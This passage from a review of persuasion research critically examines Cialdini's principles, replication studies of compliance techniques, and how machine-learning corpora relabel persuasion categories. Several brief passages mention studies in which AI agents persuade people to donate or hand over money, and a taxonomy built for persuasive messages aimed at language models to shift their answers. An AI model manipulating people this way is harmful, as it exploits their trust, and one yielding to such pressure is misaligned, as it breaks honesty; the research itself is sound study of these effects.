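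How the techniques work partly explains this. A threat is useless unless the listener knows what the speaker wants, whereas a compliment can come long before any request. Still, the combination is worrying. Of all 40 techniques, being friendly and helpful had the lowest rating for harm (2.11) and the highest for both hiddenness and effectiveness (4.23). The researchers give the example of a romance scam, in which jokes and confidences build a relationship that the scammer later uses to ask for money. The early messages would look harmless if rated one at a time.

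They also suggest using such ratings to study how recipients perceive an LLM's messages, since the model's intentions are so hard to establish. The proposal is sensible, but this study did not carry it out. Its participants imagined a human speaker, and they might find a chatbot's friendliness more or less suspicious than a stranger's.

The effectiveness ratings need the most caution. Participants rated threats only 2.70 out of 7 for effectiveness, but people may well overestimate how firmly they would resist one. An earlier meta-analysis, which the researchers cite, found a correlation of 0.42 between how effective messages seem and how effective they are, so perceived effectiveness accounts for only about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in actual effectiveness. The imagined situation was also so vague that one participant could have pictured lending a friend money and another robbing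 an employer. All the participants lived in one country.

The 21 participants who most disliked being influenced rated the techniques as slightly more harmful, effective and hidden than the 16 who minded it least.

### Questionnaires about susceptibility

People may differ in which principles sway them. To measure this, Kaptein and colleagues developed the Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale, a questionnaire with a set of statements for each of Cialdini's original six principles. The scale can also be used to test whether the principles correspond to separate tendencies. If they do, a person's answers to the scarcity statements should be similar to each other and fairly independent of their answers about authority.

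In *The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims*, Alnunu, Amin and Abu-Rayya (2021) gave a 26-item version to 1,315 people in the Arab region and abroad. Reciprocity, commitment, scarcity, authority and social proof formed five distinct factors. The three statements about liking did not form a factor or fit cleanly into another, so the researchers dropped them.

*Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion* (2020) added ten statements about unity and tested 42 statements on 302 people, nearly all of them in the United States. Unity formed a group separate from social proof, and commitment, reciprocity and scarcity also formed their own groups. Liking again did not form a distinct group, and this time neither did authority. The researchers kept only 22 of the 42 statements, removing those that did not fit clearly into one group. The result therefore shows that well-chosen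 statements can separate five principles, but not that any reasonable set of statements would.

The trouble with liking probably comes from the questionnaire's wording. One liking statement was "I accept advice from my social network", and one unity statement was "I value recommendations from my social network". Hardly anyone would agree with one and reject the other, so the questionnaire can't be used to tell whether unity is more than a form of liking. Other unity statements, such as "Community is vital, we are all here for each other", measure whether people value their community, not whether a seller can persuade them by mentioning it.

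Average scores are also hard to interpret. Alnunu and colleagues found that residents of the Arab region scored highest on susceptibility to reciprocity (6.30 out of 7) and lowest on susceptibility to authority (3.37), as did emigrants. They suggest that authority had become associated with oppression after the Arab Spring. But the questionnaire's wording may also contribute to the gap, because most people would be proud to say they repay favours and many would not be proud to say they are "very inclined to listen to authority figures".

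Researchers who start from different statements find different dimensions. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) wanted to know who falls for scams. In *We will make you like our research*, they combined existing psychological scales into a questionnaire with 54 items in ten subscales. The consistency subscale matches one of Cialdini's principles, and the social influence subscale overlaps with another, social proof. Most of the others, including self-control, sensation seeking and attitudes to risk, measure traits of the person being persuaded and match none of his principles. Such traits may predict who will lose money to a fraudster better than the principle the fraudster uses.

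The most direct test of a susceptibility score is whether it predicts behavior. At the end of the survey in *Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion*, each participant saw one of seven messages, each based on a different principle, that asked them to take an optional personality test. After the reciprocity message, 38 of 59 people took the test, compared with 15 of 41 after the unity message. The questionnaire could measure susceptibility to five of the principles, but none of these scores significantly predicted how people responded to the matching message. People with high scores for unity, scarcity or social proof were somewhat more likely to take the test whichever message they saw, which suggests that these scores partly measure a general willingness to comply.

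The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, and some messages were poor examples of their principle. The reciprocity message said that the researchers would soon approve the participant's work, which is hardly a favour because the participant was owed payment for it. In an earlier study by Kaptein and colleagues, however, people snacked less when they received messages chosen to suit their questionnaire scores than when the messages were not personalised.

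## Experiments on people with the classic techniques

People often misjudge what would sway them. Dolinski (2016) reports in *Techniques of Social Influence* that he asked his students if a stranger's light touch on the arm would affect whether they signed a petition. They were convinced it would make them refuse, but in field experiments people who feel such a touch are more likely to agree. Experiments avoid this problem because they record what people do. One group gets a request that uses the technique, a control group gets a plain request, and the difference between their responses is the technique's effect. Researchers can also test the principle behind the technique by removing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect disappears.

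### Gifts before a request

The 1971 cola experiment separates reciprocity from good mood fairly well. Participants who had received a cola from the man selling raffle tickets bought about 1.7 tickets each, against 0.9 for those who had received nothing. As reciprocity predicts, sales rose only slightly when the experimenter handed out the drinks instead, so the good mood that a free drink brings cannot account for the difference.

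Mailed surveys provide a larger body of evidence. Church's *Estimating the Effect of Incentives on Mail Survey Response Rates* (1993), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 38 studies, found that money enclosed with the questionnaire raised the response rate by about 19 percentage points on average, while money promised for its return had no reliable effect. Attention may explain part of this, since a banknote in an envelope is hard to ignore, but it does not explain the effect of the cola.

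### Door-in-the-face

Cialdini placed door-in-the-face under the same principle, although the persuader's only concession is to ask for less. In the first of the 1975 experiments by Cialdini and colleagues, an experimenter asked people to accompany juvenile offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 16.7% of those who heard only this request agreed. Others were first asked to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. After they refused, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. A third group could choose between the two tasks, and 25% chose the zoo trip.

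Another experiment in the series tested whether asking twice is enough. Some people first heard a request to take the youngsters to a museum for two hours, which is no larger than the request about the zoo. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated this experiment in Germany. In SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for a society of social psychologists, the team reports approaching 410 people at the University of Cologne, compared with 72 in the original. A reader's notes on Hypothesis (2021), a website for annotating papers, reproduce the rates:

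| What people heard | Agreed to the zoo trip, 1975 | Agreed to the zoo trip, Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger request, then the zoo | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| An equally large request, then the zoo | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| The zoo only | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The technique's advantage over a plain request shrank from 21 points to 13. If anything, the Cologne figure understates the effect, because the researchers left out people who agreed to the larger request, who would probably have gone to the zoo too.

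Averaged over many studies, the effect is smaller. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that using the technique had a correlation of 0.14 with people agreeing to a request and 0.08 with their carrying it out. If half of all people complied, a correlation of 0.14 would correspond to 43% compliance without the technique and 57% with it, and a correlation of 0.08 to 46% and 54%. The University at Buffalo (2012) describes an earlier meta-analysis with a similar result, in which the technique was much better at obtaining promises of money than the money itself. Counting pledges, as the zoo experiments did, therefore makes the technique look more effective than counting money would.

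### Four explanations of one effect

Cialdini attributes the effect to reciprocity, but contrast could also produce it, because two hours at the zoo seem short after a request for two years of counselling. O'Keefe and Figge (1997) proposed that refusing a good cause makes people feel guilty and agreeing to the smaller request relieves the guilt. Pendleton and Batson (1979) emphasised self-presentation, arguing that people worry their refusal has made a bad impression and want to repair it.

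All four explanations predict that more people will agree to the zoo trip after refusing the larger request, so the basic experiment cannot distinguish between them. Dolinski reviews results that at least partly distinguish them. The table compares each result with what the explanations predict.

| Result | Reciprocity | Contrast | Guilt | Self-presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering both requests at once works less well | fits | conflicts | fits | fits |
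| The effect disappears if someone else makes the second request | fits | conflicts | conflicts | fits |
| The effect disappears after more than a day | conflicts | fits | fits | unclear |
| A larger concession does not work better | conflicts | conflicts | fits | conflicts |
| The effect is weaker if the persuader says he would understand a refusal | unclear | unclear | fits | fits |

The effect of delay is the hardest result to explain by reciprocity. In an experiment by Cann, Sherman and Elkes (1975), 62% of people agreed to hand out 15 road-safety brochures when they heard no other request. Nearly 90% agreed if they had just refused to stand in the street counting cars for two hours, but only 50% did if the second request came 7 to 10 days after the refusal. Yet reciprocity can last much longer than that, since, as Dolinski points out, people send Christmas cards to those who sent them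 one a year ago. The obligation created by a concession, unlike that created by a gift, could plausibly lapse when the conversation ends, but nothing in the reciprocity principle implies this.

Guilt easily explains the effect of the delay, because guilt fades. It explains the effect of changing the requester less well, because a person who feels guilty about refusing to help young offenders could relieve the guilt by helping anyone who works with them. In the most direct test (Millar, 2002), the experimenter asked participants leaving a health study to record their meals for three months and, when they refused, for four days. The technique worked only if the experimenter had said both that their refusal would harm the study and that the shorter record would be just as useful. The request shrank by the same amount in every condition, so if people agreed simply to repay a concession, the technique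 should have worked in all of them.

Guilt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues, concluded that the technique needs a prosocial topic, as guilt would predict. But Ebster and Neumayr (2008) found that it worked at a hut in the Austrian Alps, where the seller offered passers-by two pounds of cheese for eight euros and then one pound for four. This sold more than offering one pound alone, and few walkers are likely to have felt guilty about declining the first offer. Sales rose most when the seller dressed and spoke like a local and remarked that two pounds was probably too much, which drew attention to the concession.

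The table supports the self-presentation explanation more than direct tests do. If this explanation is right, the technique should work better when the first request is moderate rather than large, because refusing a moderate request is more embarrassing. Pendleton and Batson found some support for this, but Reeves and colleagues, including Cialdini, could not reproduce it in 1991.

Abrahams and Bell (1994) tested the competing explanations in a single experiment on sponsoring a march for people with AIDS. They varied the size of the first request (10 or 30 hours of work), whether participants expected further contact with the persuader, and whether he stressed that he was asking for less. The technique raised agreement from 25.9% to 66.4%. The size of the first request made no difference, which is evidence against the contrast explanation. The other two factors mattered only in particular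 conditions, so the experiment did not identify why the technique worked.

A fifth possible mechanism is that refusing reminds people of their own standards about helping. Tusing and Dillard (2000), in *The psychological reality of the door-in-the-face*, asked people to read about exchanges of this kind and judge what they resembled. Participants thought the exchanges were closer to helping than to bargaining. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because people who read about an exchange may describe it differently from people who have just refused someone. But it suggests that "concession" is a researcher's term and may not be how other people would describe what happens.

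Contrast has the least support of these explanations. Reciprocity is still a reasonable label, especially given the change-of-requester result, but the Cologne team's claim that its results support reciprocity is too strong. Contrast also predicts that an equally large first request will fail. Guilt theorists could explain that failure too, since people who have just refused to spend two hours at a museum probably don't have two hours for the zoo either. In the original experiment, only 1 of the 16 people who refused the museum trip agreed to the zoo trip.

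### Foot-in-the-door

Foot-in-the-door reverses the order of the requests, making the small one first. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had someone ask householders for permission to put a large road-safety billboard in their front gardens. Only 16.7% of those who had heard no earlier request agreed. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked other householders either to display a small sign about safe driving or to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful. Of those asked to display the sign, 76% agreed to the billboard. Of those asked to sign the petition, 47.4% agreed, even though it had nothing to do with driving.

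Reciprocity is unlikely to explain this, because the second request came from an apparent stranger after a long delay, and door-in-the-face fails under either condition. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* also found across studies that delay did not matter for foot-in-the-door, but door-in-the-face needed a short one. This is good evidence that the two techniques have different mechanisms, and another reason to doubt Petrova and colleagues' decision to put both under commitment and consistency.

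The evidence that consistency explains foot-in-the-door is less clear. Freedman and Fraser thought that people who help once begin to see themselves as the kind of person who helps. Dolinski objects that participants hear dozens of other requests in the two weeks between the researcher's requests and refuse some of them, so it is hard to see why the researcher's first request should shape their self-image more than the rest. He suggests that people think back to the first request only when the second, harder one makes them hesitate.

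Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) tested consistency by measuring how much people valued it. Among those who valued it highly, 66% agreed to fill in a 50-item questionnaire if they had first answered three quick questions, and 50% agreed if they had not. Among the others, the quick questions made no real difference (68% and 71%). This is the right kind of test because the principle predicts who should respond. But the two groups who valued consistency highly had only about 50 people each, so a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the technique did nothing. Burger (1999) reviewed the research in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* and concluded that consistency is one of six processes that can affect the outcome, along with self-perception, commitment, conformity, reactance and the way people explain behaviour.

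Foot-in-the-door has not replicated as well as door-in-the-face. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. No study has found an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's, and the average correlation in the 1984 meta-analysis was 0.17.

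If consistency is a broad tendency, one good deed should also lead to another outside foot-in-the-door experiments. The first of two meta-analyses in Ferguson's *Influences of past moral behavior* (2024) combined 217 results from more than 31,000 participants. A first good deed reliably led to further good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests. In studies that measured bad behaviour, people who had just done something good behaved worse, as if they had earned permission. These results support the foot-in-the-door technique but count against any simple version of the consistency principle.

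### Hotel towels

Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius published the hotel experiments in 2008. In the first, 35.1% of guests reused their towels after reading an environmental appeal, and 44.1% after reading that most other guests did so. In the second, 49.3% reused them when the sign described earlier guests in the same room. Bohner and Schlüter (2014) tried similar signs in Germany and found them no more effective than the environmental appeal. Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016) then combined seven towel experiments and found that the overall evidence still favoured the signs about other guests.

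A hotel guest alone in a bathroom has little reason to conform for show, which supports Cialdini's view that people treat what others do as evidence of the right choice. But most guests probably already think reusing towels is good, and the towel sign may only remove an excuse for not doing it. So the experiments do not establish that "most customers buy the extended warranty" would sell warranties, although a coder would label both messages social proof.

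### Three kinds of scarcity

Scarcity covers messages that differ even more. A shop could tell a customer that an offer on headphones ends tonight (limited time), that the maker produced only 200 pairs (limited stock) or that the headphones are selling out fast (high demand). The high-demand message is also social proof, because it reports what other buyers have chosen.

Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) partly separated the two principles with an experiment on cookies. Participants rated a cookie from a jar that held either two or ten, and found it more desirable when there were two. In some cases the experimenter replaced a jar of ten with a jar of two, and explained either that other participants had needed the cookies or that there had been a mistake. The cookies were most attractive when other people's demand had caused the shortage. Two cookies were left in both cases, so demand must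 have increased their appeal beyond the effect of scarcity alone.

It is harder to show that scarcity works independently of social proof. Participants wanted cookies more when the jar held two rather than ten, even when nobody mentioned demand, but they may have assumed that other people had taken the rest. Cialdini notes in *Influence* that participants wanted the scarce cookies more but did not find them any tastier. That fits reactance better than the idea that people treat rarity as a sign of quality.

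Later marketing research gives another reason to keep the three kinds apart. *Scarcity Tactics in Marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 131 studies of scarcity messages and found that messages about high demand worked best for practical products, while messages about limited supply worked best for non-essential ones. A single average for "scarcity" would hide this difference and make the effect of a particular message harder to predict. The outcome was what people said they intended to buy, so the effects on sales may differ.

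### What the words leave open

Dolinski mentions a shoe seller who "can't find" the customer's size and returns some minutes later with the last pair. A coder would label this scarcity. But the customer may buy because the seller went to some trouble for her, which is reciprocity, or because she doesn't want her wait to have been wasted. Researchers could test these explanations by varying the search and the stock separately. One seller would fetch the last pair at once, and another would search for a while and return with one of many pairs. A coder who has only the transcript can see that the seller mentioned limited stock, but can't tell which of these reasons led the customer to buy.

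The wording used within a single technique can change the result a good deal. Guéguen and colleagues (2013) had a young woman ask men in the street to take home a 45-question survey about food, and 30% agreed. Other men first answered eight quick questions about odd jobs around the house. Of these, 60% took the survey when nearly everyone would answer no to the questions, such as whether they had ever installed a solar water heater, and 83% did when nearly everyone would answer yes. Both versions are foot-in-the-door, and a coder would put both under consistency, but a study that used only one would have reported an effect of either 30 or 53 percentage points.

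A different request can even reverse the effect. Magdalena Paska (2002) asked drivers at a Polish supermarket to sign a petition against parking spaces for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. When she first asked drivers to help collect signatures, they all refused, and only 12.5% then signed. Reciprocity predicts the opposite, since she had made a concession. Consistency explains the result better, because someone who has just refused to campaign against disabled drivers would contradict himself by signing. The University of Texas at Austin's *Popular door in the face persuasion strategy can sometimes backfire* (2013) reports a related result for people who tend to think abstractly. After refusing an extreme request for a good cause, they rated themselves as more selfish than concrete thinkers did, and the technique could backfire with them. The persuader does the same thing as in the zoo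 experiment, but these people seem to have drawn a different conclusion about themselves from refusing.

Defenders of the principles can accept most of this. Dolinski doubts that every technique belongs under one of Cialdini's original six principles, but he thinks the principles explain many phenomena very well. He also argues that several explanations of door-in-the-face may be true at once, and that the most important one may vary with the situation, so guilt could matter most in a charity appeal and reciprocity at the cheese hut. Burger makes a similar case for foot-in-the-door. On this view, "reciprocity" is a working summary of why people often comply, and it can be useful to a fund-raiser or a teacher even if it leaves out some causes.

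That is a good defence of the principles as a guide to persuasion, but it weakens them as labels for measurement. If researchers can switch to guilt or self-presentation whenever reciprocity predicts the wrong result, the label predicts little until someone specifies when each explanation applies. A coder who records only the two requests avoids this problem, because that description is correct whichever explanation is right.

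## How machine learning adopted and changed the categories

A program that labels persuasion usually learns from a corpus, a collection of texts in which people have already marked the categories. Its only input is the text, so it cannot learn to recognise feelings such as obligation or guilt directly. Researchers building these corpora therefore redefined the psychologists' categories in terms of wording, and some categories kept their names but changed meaning.

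Early work stayed close to the original principles. *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (Iyer and Sycara, 2019) describes a corpus of 37 hostage-negotiation transcripts whose makers labelled every utterance by Cialdini's six principles, with commitment and consistency as separate labels. Iyer and Sycara themselves use a list of 14 tactics for blogs, speeches and court arguments, which draws on Cialdini and on Marwell and Schmitt. Several of its definitions begin with "mentions". A scarcity message "mentions rarity, urgency, or opportunity of some outcome", and the label closest to reciprocity, "favors/debts", applies to a message that mentions "returning a favor or injury".

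Definitions like these are easier to apply because coders don't have to guess what anyone feels. They are also broader, so the same label now covers both revenge and gratitude. One of the examples of scarcity is "It is only going to go downhill from here", which implies some urgency but doesn't mention anything rare.

### Requests for donations, loans and pizza

For *Persuasion for Good* (2019), Wang, Shi and colleagues had pairs of online workers hold 1,017 typed conversations. One worker in each pair tried to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. Four research assistants labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations, using ten labels. Wang and colleagues call these labels strategies, although most are techniques or simply topics.

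| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical appeal | A donation could "help many young children". |
| Emotion appeal | "This should make you mad and want to help." |
| Credibility appeal | "the charity is highly rated" |
| Foot-in-the-door | "And sometimes even a small help is a lot" |
| Self-modeling | "I will donate to Save the Children myself." |
| Personal story | "I like to give a little money to charity each month." |
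| Donation information | "Your donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." |
| Source-related inquiry | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" |
| Task-related inquiry | "Do you want to know the organization more?" |
| Personal-related inquiry | "Do you have kids?" |

None of Cialdini's principles has its own label here. The sentence in the foot-in-the-door row continues with "many others will do the same", which is social proof, but the coders had no label for that. "Credibility appeal" covers both citing a charity's good ratings and merely giving its website address.

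The ten labels came from persuasion theories and a reading of ten of the conversations. Before they began, the persuaders had also received tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences. The corpus therefore cannot show how often people would use each technique without such tips, and the good fit between labels and conversations is weaker evidence than it appears that the labels cover the techniques people use.

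Wang and colleagues tested which labels were associated with donating. Petrova and colleagues report that only "donation information" had a statistically significant association, and that the test did not correct for trying several labels. Sentences with this label explain how to pay and tend to come late in a conversation, so some people may have heard them because they had already decided to give.

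Chen and Yang (2021), in *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, objected that lists made for one platform are hard to use on another. They combined several earlier schemes into eight labels and applied them to written requests from three sources: Kiva, which carries appeals for interest-free loans; Random Acts of Pizza, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for a free pizza; and r/borrow, another Reddit forum, where people ask for loans with interest.

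Chen and Yang took the division between shortcuts and careful thought from Petty and Cacioppo and from Chaiken. They counted commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity as shortcuts, and credibility, evidence and impact as content that a reader has to evaluate. They included social proof in credibility, so "most people do it" falls under careful thought. So does trust in credentials, although trusting an expert is a typical shortcut in Chaiken's model. Their table of correspondences also links an earlier scheme's "ethos" to emotion, but Aristotle used the term for the speaker's character.

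Chen and Yang keep the term "scarcity" but change its meaning. They define it as people "emphasizing on the urgency, rare of their needs", and one example is "I haven't ate a meal in two days." In Cialdini's sense, a customer wants the headphones more because she may not get them. Here the writer lacks something, and the reader isn't about to miss out on anything. If the appeal works, it is probably because the reader feels sympathy.

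Reciprocity changed too. The definition begins with "Responding to a positive action with another positive action", which Cialdini could accept, but in neither example has the reader received anything before the request. In one, the borrower offers interest on a loan ("I will pay 5% interest no later than May 1, 2016"). In the other, the borrower promises to "pay it forward" to a stranger after the next pay cheque.

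Hand-labelling is slow, so the coders read only a sample of about 5% of the posts. To learn from the rest, Chen and Yang's program also used the outcome of each request, such as whether the writer got a pizza, on the assumption that outcomes carry some information about the strategies in the sentences. This is a sensible way to make up for having few labels, but it makes the program's labels poor evidence about which strategies succeed, because the outcomes helped determine those labels.

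### News and propaganda

Another group of corpora began with propaganda. In 2019, Da San Martino and colleagues labelled English news articles with 18 techniques. By 2023 the list had grown to 23 techniques in six groups, and a separate version for memes has 22. The current list of 25 adds appeal to pity and false equivalence. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 222 documents, made up of Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts.

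They call the six groups strategies:

- Attack on reputation has five techniques, including name-calling and casting doubt on someone's competence.
- Justification also has five, including appeals to authority, popularity, values and fear.
- Distraction has four, such as whataboutism, which answers a criticism with a counter-accusation.
- Simplification has four, such as the false dilemma, which offers two options when there are more.
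- Call consists of slogans, phrases that shut down discussion, and appeals to time.
- Manipulative wording has four, including loaded language and repetition.

The list is more like a textbook of fallacies than a guide to selling. It includes authority and social proof (renamed "appeal to popularity"), but both now support arguments about what is true or right. Coders apply "appeal to authority" whether or not the authority is a real expert, so the label does not imply bad reasoning. Flag waving, an appeal to the pride or interests of a group, overlaps with unity. Consistency appears mainly as "appeal to hypocrisy", in which a speaker accuses an opponent of contradicting himself, whereas Cialdini's persuader reminds listeners of their own commitments.

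Reciprocity, liking and scarcity have no label. The nearest to scarcity is appeal to time, which Piskorski and colleagues define by "the idea that the time has come for a particular action". Their example is Martin Luther King's line "Now is the time to make real the promises of democracy." A shop that says its offer ends tonight also wants people to act now, but the reason it gives is that they will otherwise lose the chance.

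This scheme also has no label for a sound argument with good evidence. Coders found at least one technique in 46% of the Polish sentences, 50% of the Bulgarian and 59% of the Russian. The remaining sentences may contain much ordinary reasoning that persuaded some readers.

Researchers have applied this scheme to AI-written text. *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025) presents 134,136 messages that LLMs wrote about 972 news articles, covering the 23 techniques of the 2023 version. That works out to exactly six messages for each combination of article and technique. The collection may be useful for training a detector, but its even spread comes from the design, so it isn't evidence of which techniques an LLM would choose or whether it would use one that isn't on the list.

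### A list made for messages to models

In 2024 Zeng and colleagues published a taxonomy of 13 strategies and 40 techniques, which they made to study persuasive messages aimed at language models. Its strategies include information-based, credibility-based, norm-based, commitment-based, relationship-based, exchange-based, emotion-based and scarcity-based persuasion. The taxonomy has rough counterparts for most of Cialdini's principles, and it also includes arguments and evidence, which his list omits.

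That breadth may explain why researchers now use Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy for messages to people. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to persuade people to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or book a featured hotel. They had an LLM label each of the agents' sentences using the taxonomy, with an extra label for greetings and small talk. *Spontaneous Persuasion* also groups logical appeals and evidence as "information-based".

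Other studies use the categories to write messages. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) adapts six of the techniques to test whether a model will change its answer to a multiple-choice question. Each message presents one answer as correct and then adds an appeal of the chosen type. Because each message is labeled before it is written, a reader would still have to check that the finished text uses the intended technique and no other.

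### Four principles in six schemes

The table tracks four of Cialdini's principles across these lists and the one Petrova and colleagues made in 2026. It compares only the broad strategies from Zeng and colleagues' list.

| Scheme | Reciprocity | Scarcity | Social proof | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and Sycara, 14 tactics | renamed "favors/debts" | kept, but wider | renamed "popularity" | renamed "VIP" |
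| Wang and colleagues, 10 labels | dropped | dropped | dropped | merged into "credibility appeal" |
| Chen and Yang, 8 labels | kept, but includes promised repayment | kept, but means the writer's need | merged into "credibility" | merged into "credibility" |
| Piskorski and colleagues, 25 techniques | dropped | dropped ("appeal to time" is closest) | renamed "appeal to popularity" | kept as "appeal to authority" |
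| Zeng and colleagues, 13 strategies | "exchange-based" is closest | kept as "scarcity-based" | "norm-based" is closest | merged into "credibility-based" |
| Petrova and colleagues, 41 labels | split into "reciprocity", "pre-giving" and "debt" | split into "scarcity" and "urgency" | kept | split into "authority", "expertise" and "credibility appeal" |

A category's name doesn't reliably show what it means in these lists. Most of them keep the name "scarcity", but Chen and Yang use it for a different appeal. Social proof usually has another name, but "appeal to popularity" is recognisably the same idea.

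Splitting a principle into several labels can also hide how often persuaders use it. In Petrova and colleagues' relabelling of the charity conversations, the main LLM assigned "credibility appeal" to 683 turns, and "authority" and "expertise" to seven each. Anyone who counted only "authority" would conclude that the persuaders almost never used the principle.

### An offer to match a donation

Within seven years, researchers have classified an offer to match a donation under self-modeling, commitment and reciprocity, and each label implies a different reason why someone would give. Wang and colleagues use one persuader's line from the charity conversations, "I will match your donation," as an example of self-modeling, because the persuader sets an example for the other person to follow. Chen and Yang's table lists self-modeling under commitment. Petrova and colleagues, who relabelled the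 same corpus, use a nearly identical offer, "Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself", as an example of reciprocity.

Cialdini's reciprocity begins with something the listener has received. In the 1971 experiment, people were given their cola before anyone mentioned raffle tickets, and they could keep it without buying a ticket. With a matching offer, the listener has to give first, the persuader's gift depends on the listener's, and both gifts go to a charity. The offer therefore resembles the $50 promised for a completed survey more than the $5 cheque enclosed with the survey. Marwell and Schmitt's "promise" might be a closer label, although their promises reward the listener. Petrova and colleagues' list also includes "promise", but the main LLM never assigned it.

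In another sentence from the corpus, the persuader, rather than the person being persuaded, claims to feel bound by the other's generosity. The persuader told the other worker that if she gave the full 30 cents, "i will have no moral right to donate less".

An offer to match the listener's donation does not meet Cialdini's definition of reciprocity, because the match is conditional on her donating. The label still has some merit, since she may regard the offer as a kindness to a cause she cares about and feel that she should respond. Cialdini also extends reciprocity beyond gifts to concessions, as in door-in-the-face, but there the persuader has already conceded by the time of the second request. A donation already made in the listener's name would come much closer to his definition.

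An experiment could test the difference by telling some people that the persuader will give a dollar if they do, and others that the persuader has just given a dollar in their name. If people act from obligation, the second message should work at least as well as the first. If they mainly want the charity to receive more for each dollar they give, the first should work better, because their gift brings in another dollar only under that offer.

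The label affects how to read one of Petrova and colleagues' main findings, that reciprocity was the technique most consistently associated with giving. People donated in 72.2% of the conversations where the main LLM identified reciprocity and in 52.2% of the others. The gap was smaller with the other two models' labels, at 5.8 and 10.4 percentage points. The matching offer they quote begins "That's great!", which suggests that the other worker had already agreed to give or at least said something encouraging. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that persuaders may turn to reciprocity after such a sign. If many of the turns with this label are matching offers to willing donors, we can learn little from the finding about returning favours.

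### Why the lists changed

Some changes follow from the need for labels that coders can recognize in a text, although some techniques are harder to recognize than others. Piskorski and colleagues report that their coders had particular trouble with straw man arguments, which distort an opponent's position, because they had to remember what the opponent had said. False equivalence required them to know the subject well enough to see that a comparison was flawed.

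Rarity also puts pressure on a list, because a program needs examples to learn from. In the Slavic corpus, loaded language occurs 1,110 times and false equivalence 74 times. Piskorski and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language, and the results for appeal to authority show what scarce data can do:

| Language | Training sentences with the label | Test sentences with the label | F1 |
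|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 71 | 12 | 0.61 |
| Bulgarian | 35 | 6 | 0 |
| Russian | 17 | 4 | 0 |

The test sets are so small that the exact scores mean little. But an F1 of 0 means the program did not correctly identify a single case.

Chen and Yang merged rare labels into "other", separately for each site. This removed the commitment, scarcity and emotion labels from r/borrow, credibility and commitment from the pizza forum, and reciprocity and emotion from Kiva. Merging makes the classifier's task easier, but it also hides any effects those techniques have.

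A technique may seem rare only because of where researchers looked. Fan and colleagues' donation agent produced two sentences that the LLM labelled scarcity-based, while their hotel agent produced 282, or 15% of its output. A list for charity appeals could reasonably leave scarcity out. Someone who used that list to study AI booking assistants would miss one of their most common techniques, and high agreement between coders would not reveal the omission.

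The categories also depend on what a corpus is for. Wang and colleagues wanted to build a chatbot that raises money, so they needed labels for asking whether someone has children and for explaining how to pay. Piskorski and colleagues wanted to help detect manipulation in public debate, so they needed to distinguish kinds of attack and evasion. Each list reasonably omits categories that the other needs.

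### Sentences and whole conversations

Wang and colleagues labelled individual sentences because half of the turns in their corpus contained more than two sentences with different meanings. A turn that cites the charity's ratings and then describes a hungry child can therefore receive a label for each. Petrova and colleagues gave each turn a single label, so they had to drop one of the two in such cases.

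Chen, Ghosal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding* that a coder can hardly infer the right label for some sentences without reading the one before. In one conversation from the corpus, the persuader's whole sentence is "I do." It is labeled self-modeling, which makes sense only because the other worker had asked, "Do you donate to this charity?"

Labeling works worst for techniques that consist of a sequence, such as foot-in-the-door. In the example conversation that Wang and colleagues print, the persuader first asks for "some small percentage" of the other worker's reward and later proposes that both give all of it, which is close to a textbook case of foot-in-the-door. Yet the first request is labeled "proposition of donation" and the last "donation confirmation", neither of which counts as persuasion in their scheme. The "foot-in-the-door" label went to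 a remark in between, that a "small amount of money can mean a lot", which contains no request and was apparently given the label because of the word "small".

In the Slavic corpus, the Polish classifier was trained on 176 sentences with an appeal to values and 176 with repetition, but it reached an F1 of 0.61 on appeals to values and only 0.21 on repetition. The number of examples probably explains less of this difference than the context needed to recognize each technique. Words such as "freedom" and "democracy" can be spotted in a single sentence, while a phrase is a repetition only if it appeared earlier in the text.

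Chen and colleagues added a component that learns which labels tend to follow which, but it did not improve the results. They suggest this is because persuaders follow no strict sequence. Wang and colleagues had found only loose patterns, such as questions about the charity in the first three turns. Another possible reason is that the labels had already lost some of the order, as in the foot-in-the-door example.

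*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* labels whole conversations, which keeps the order of the messages available to the labeller. An LLM reads the full transcript and names the three main strategies from Chen and Yang's eight. It mostly chose evidence, credibility and impact. The labels are a reasonable summary of what a persuader relied on, but they don't show where or how often each strategy occurred. Because the number is fixed at three, a single warning that time is running out would probably be left out, even if it was what changed the listener's mind, and a message with one clear appeal would still receive three labels.

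Petrova and colleagues had LLMs label one turn at a time, with up to five earlier turns as context. This is enough context to interpret "I do", but not to recognise foot-in-the-door if the small request came six turns earlier.

### Whether one list can serve every domain

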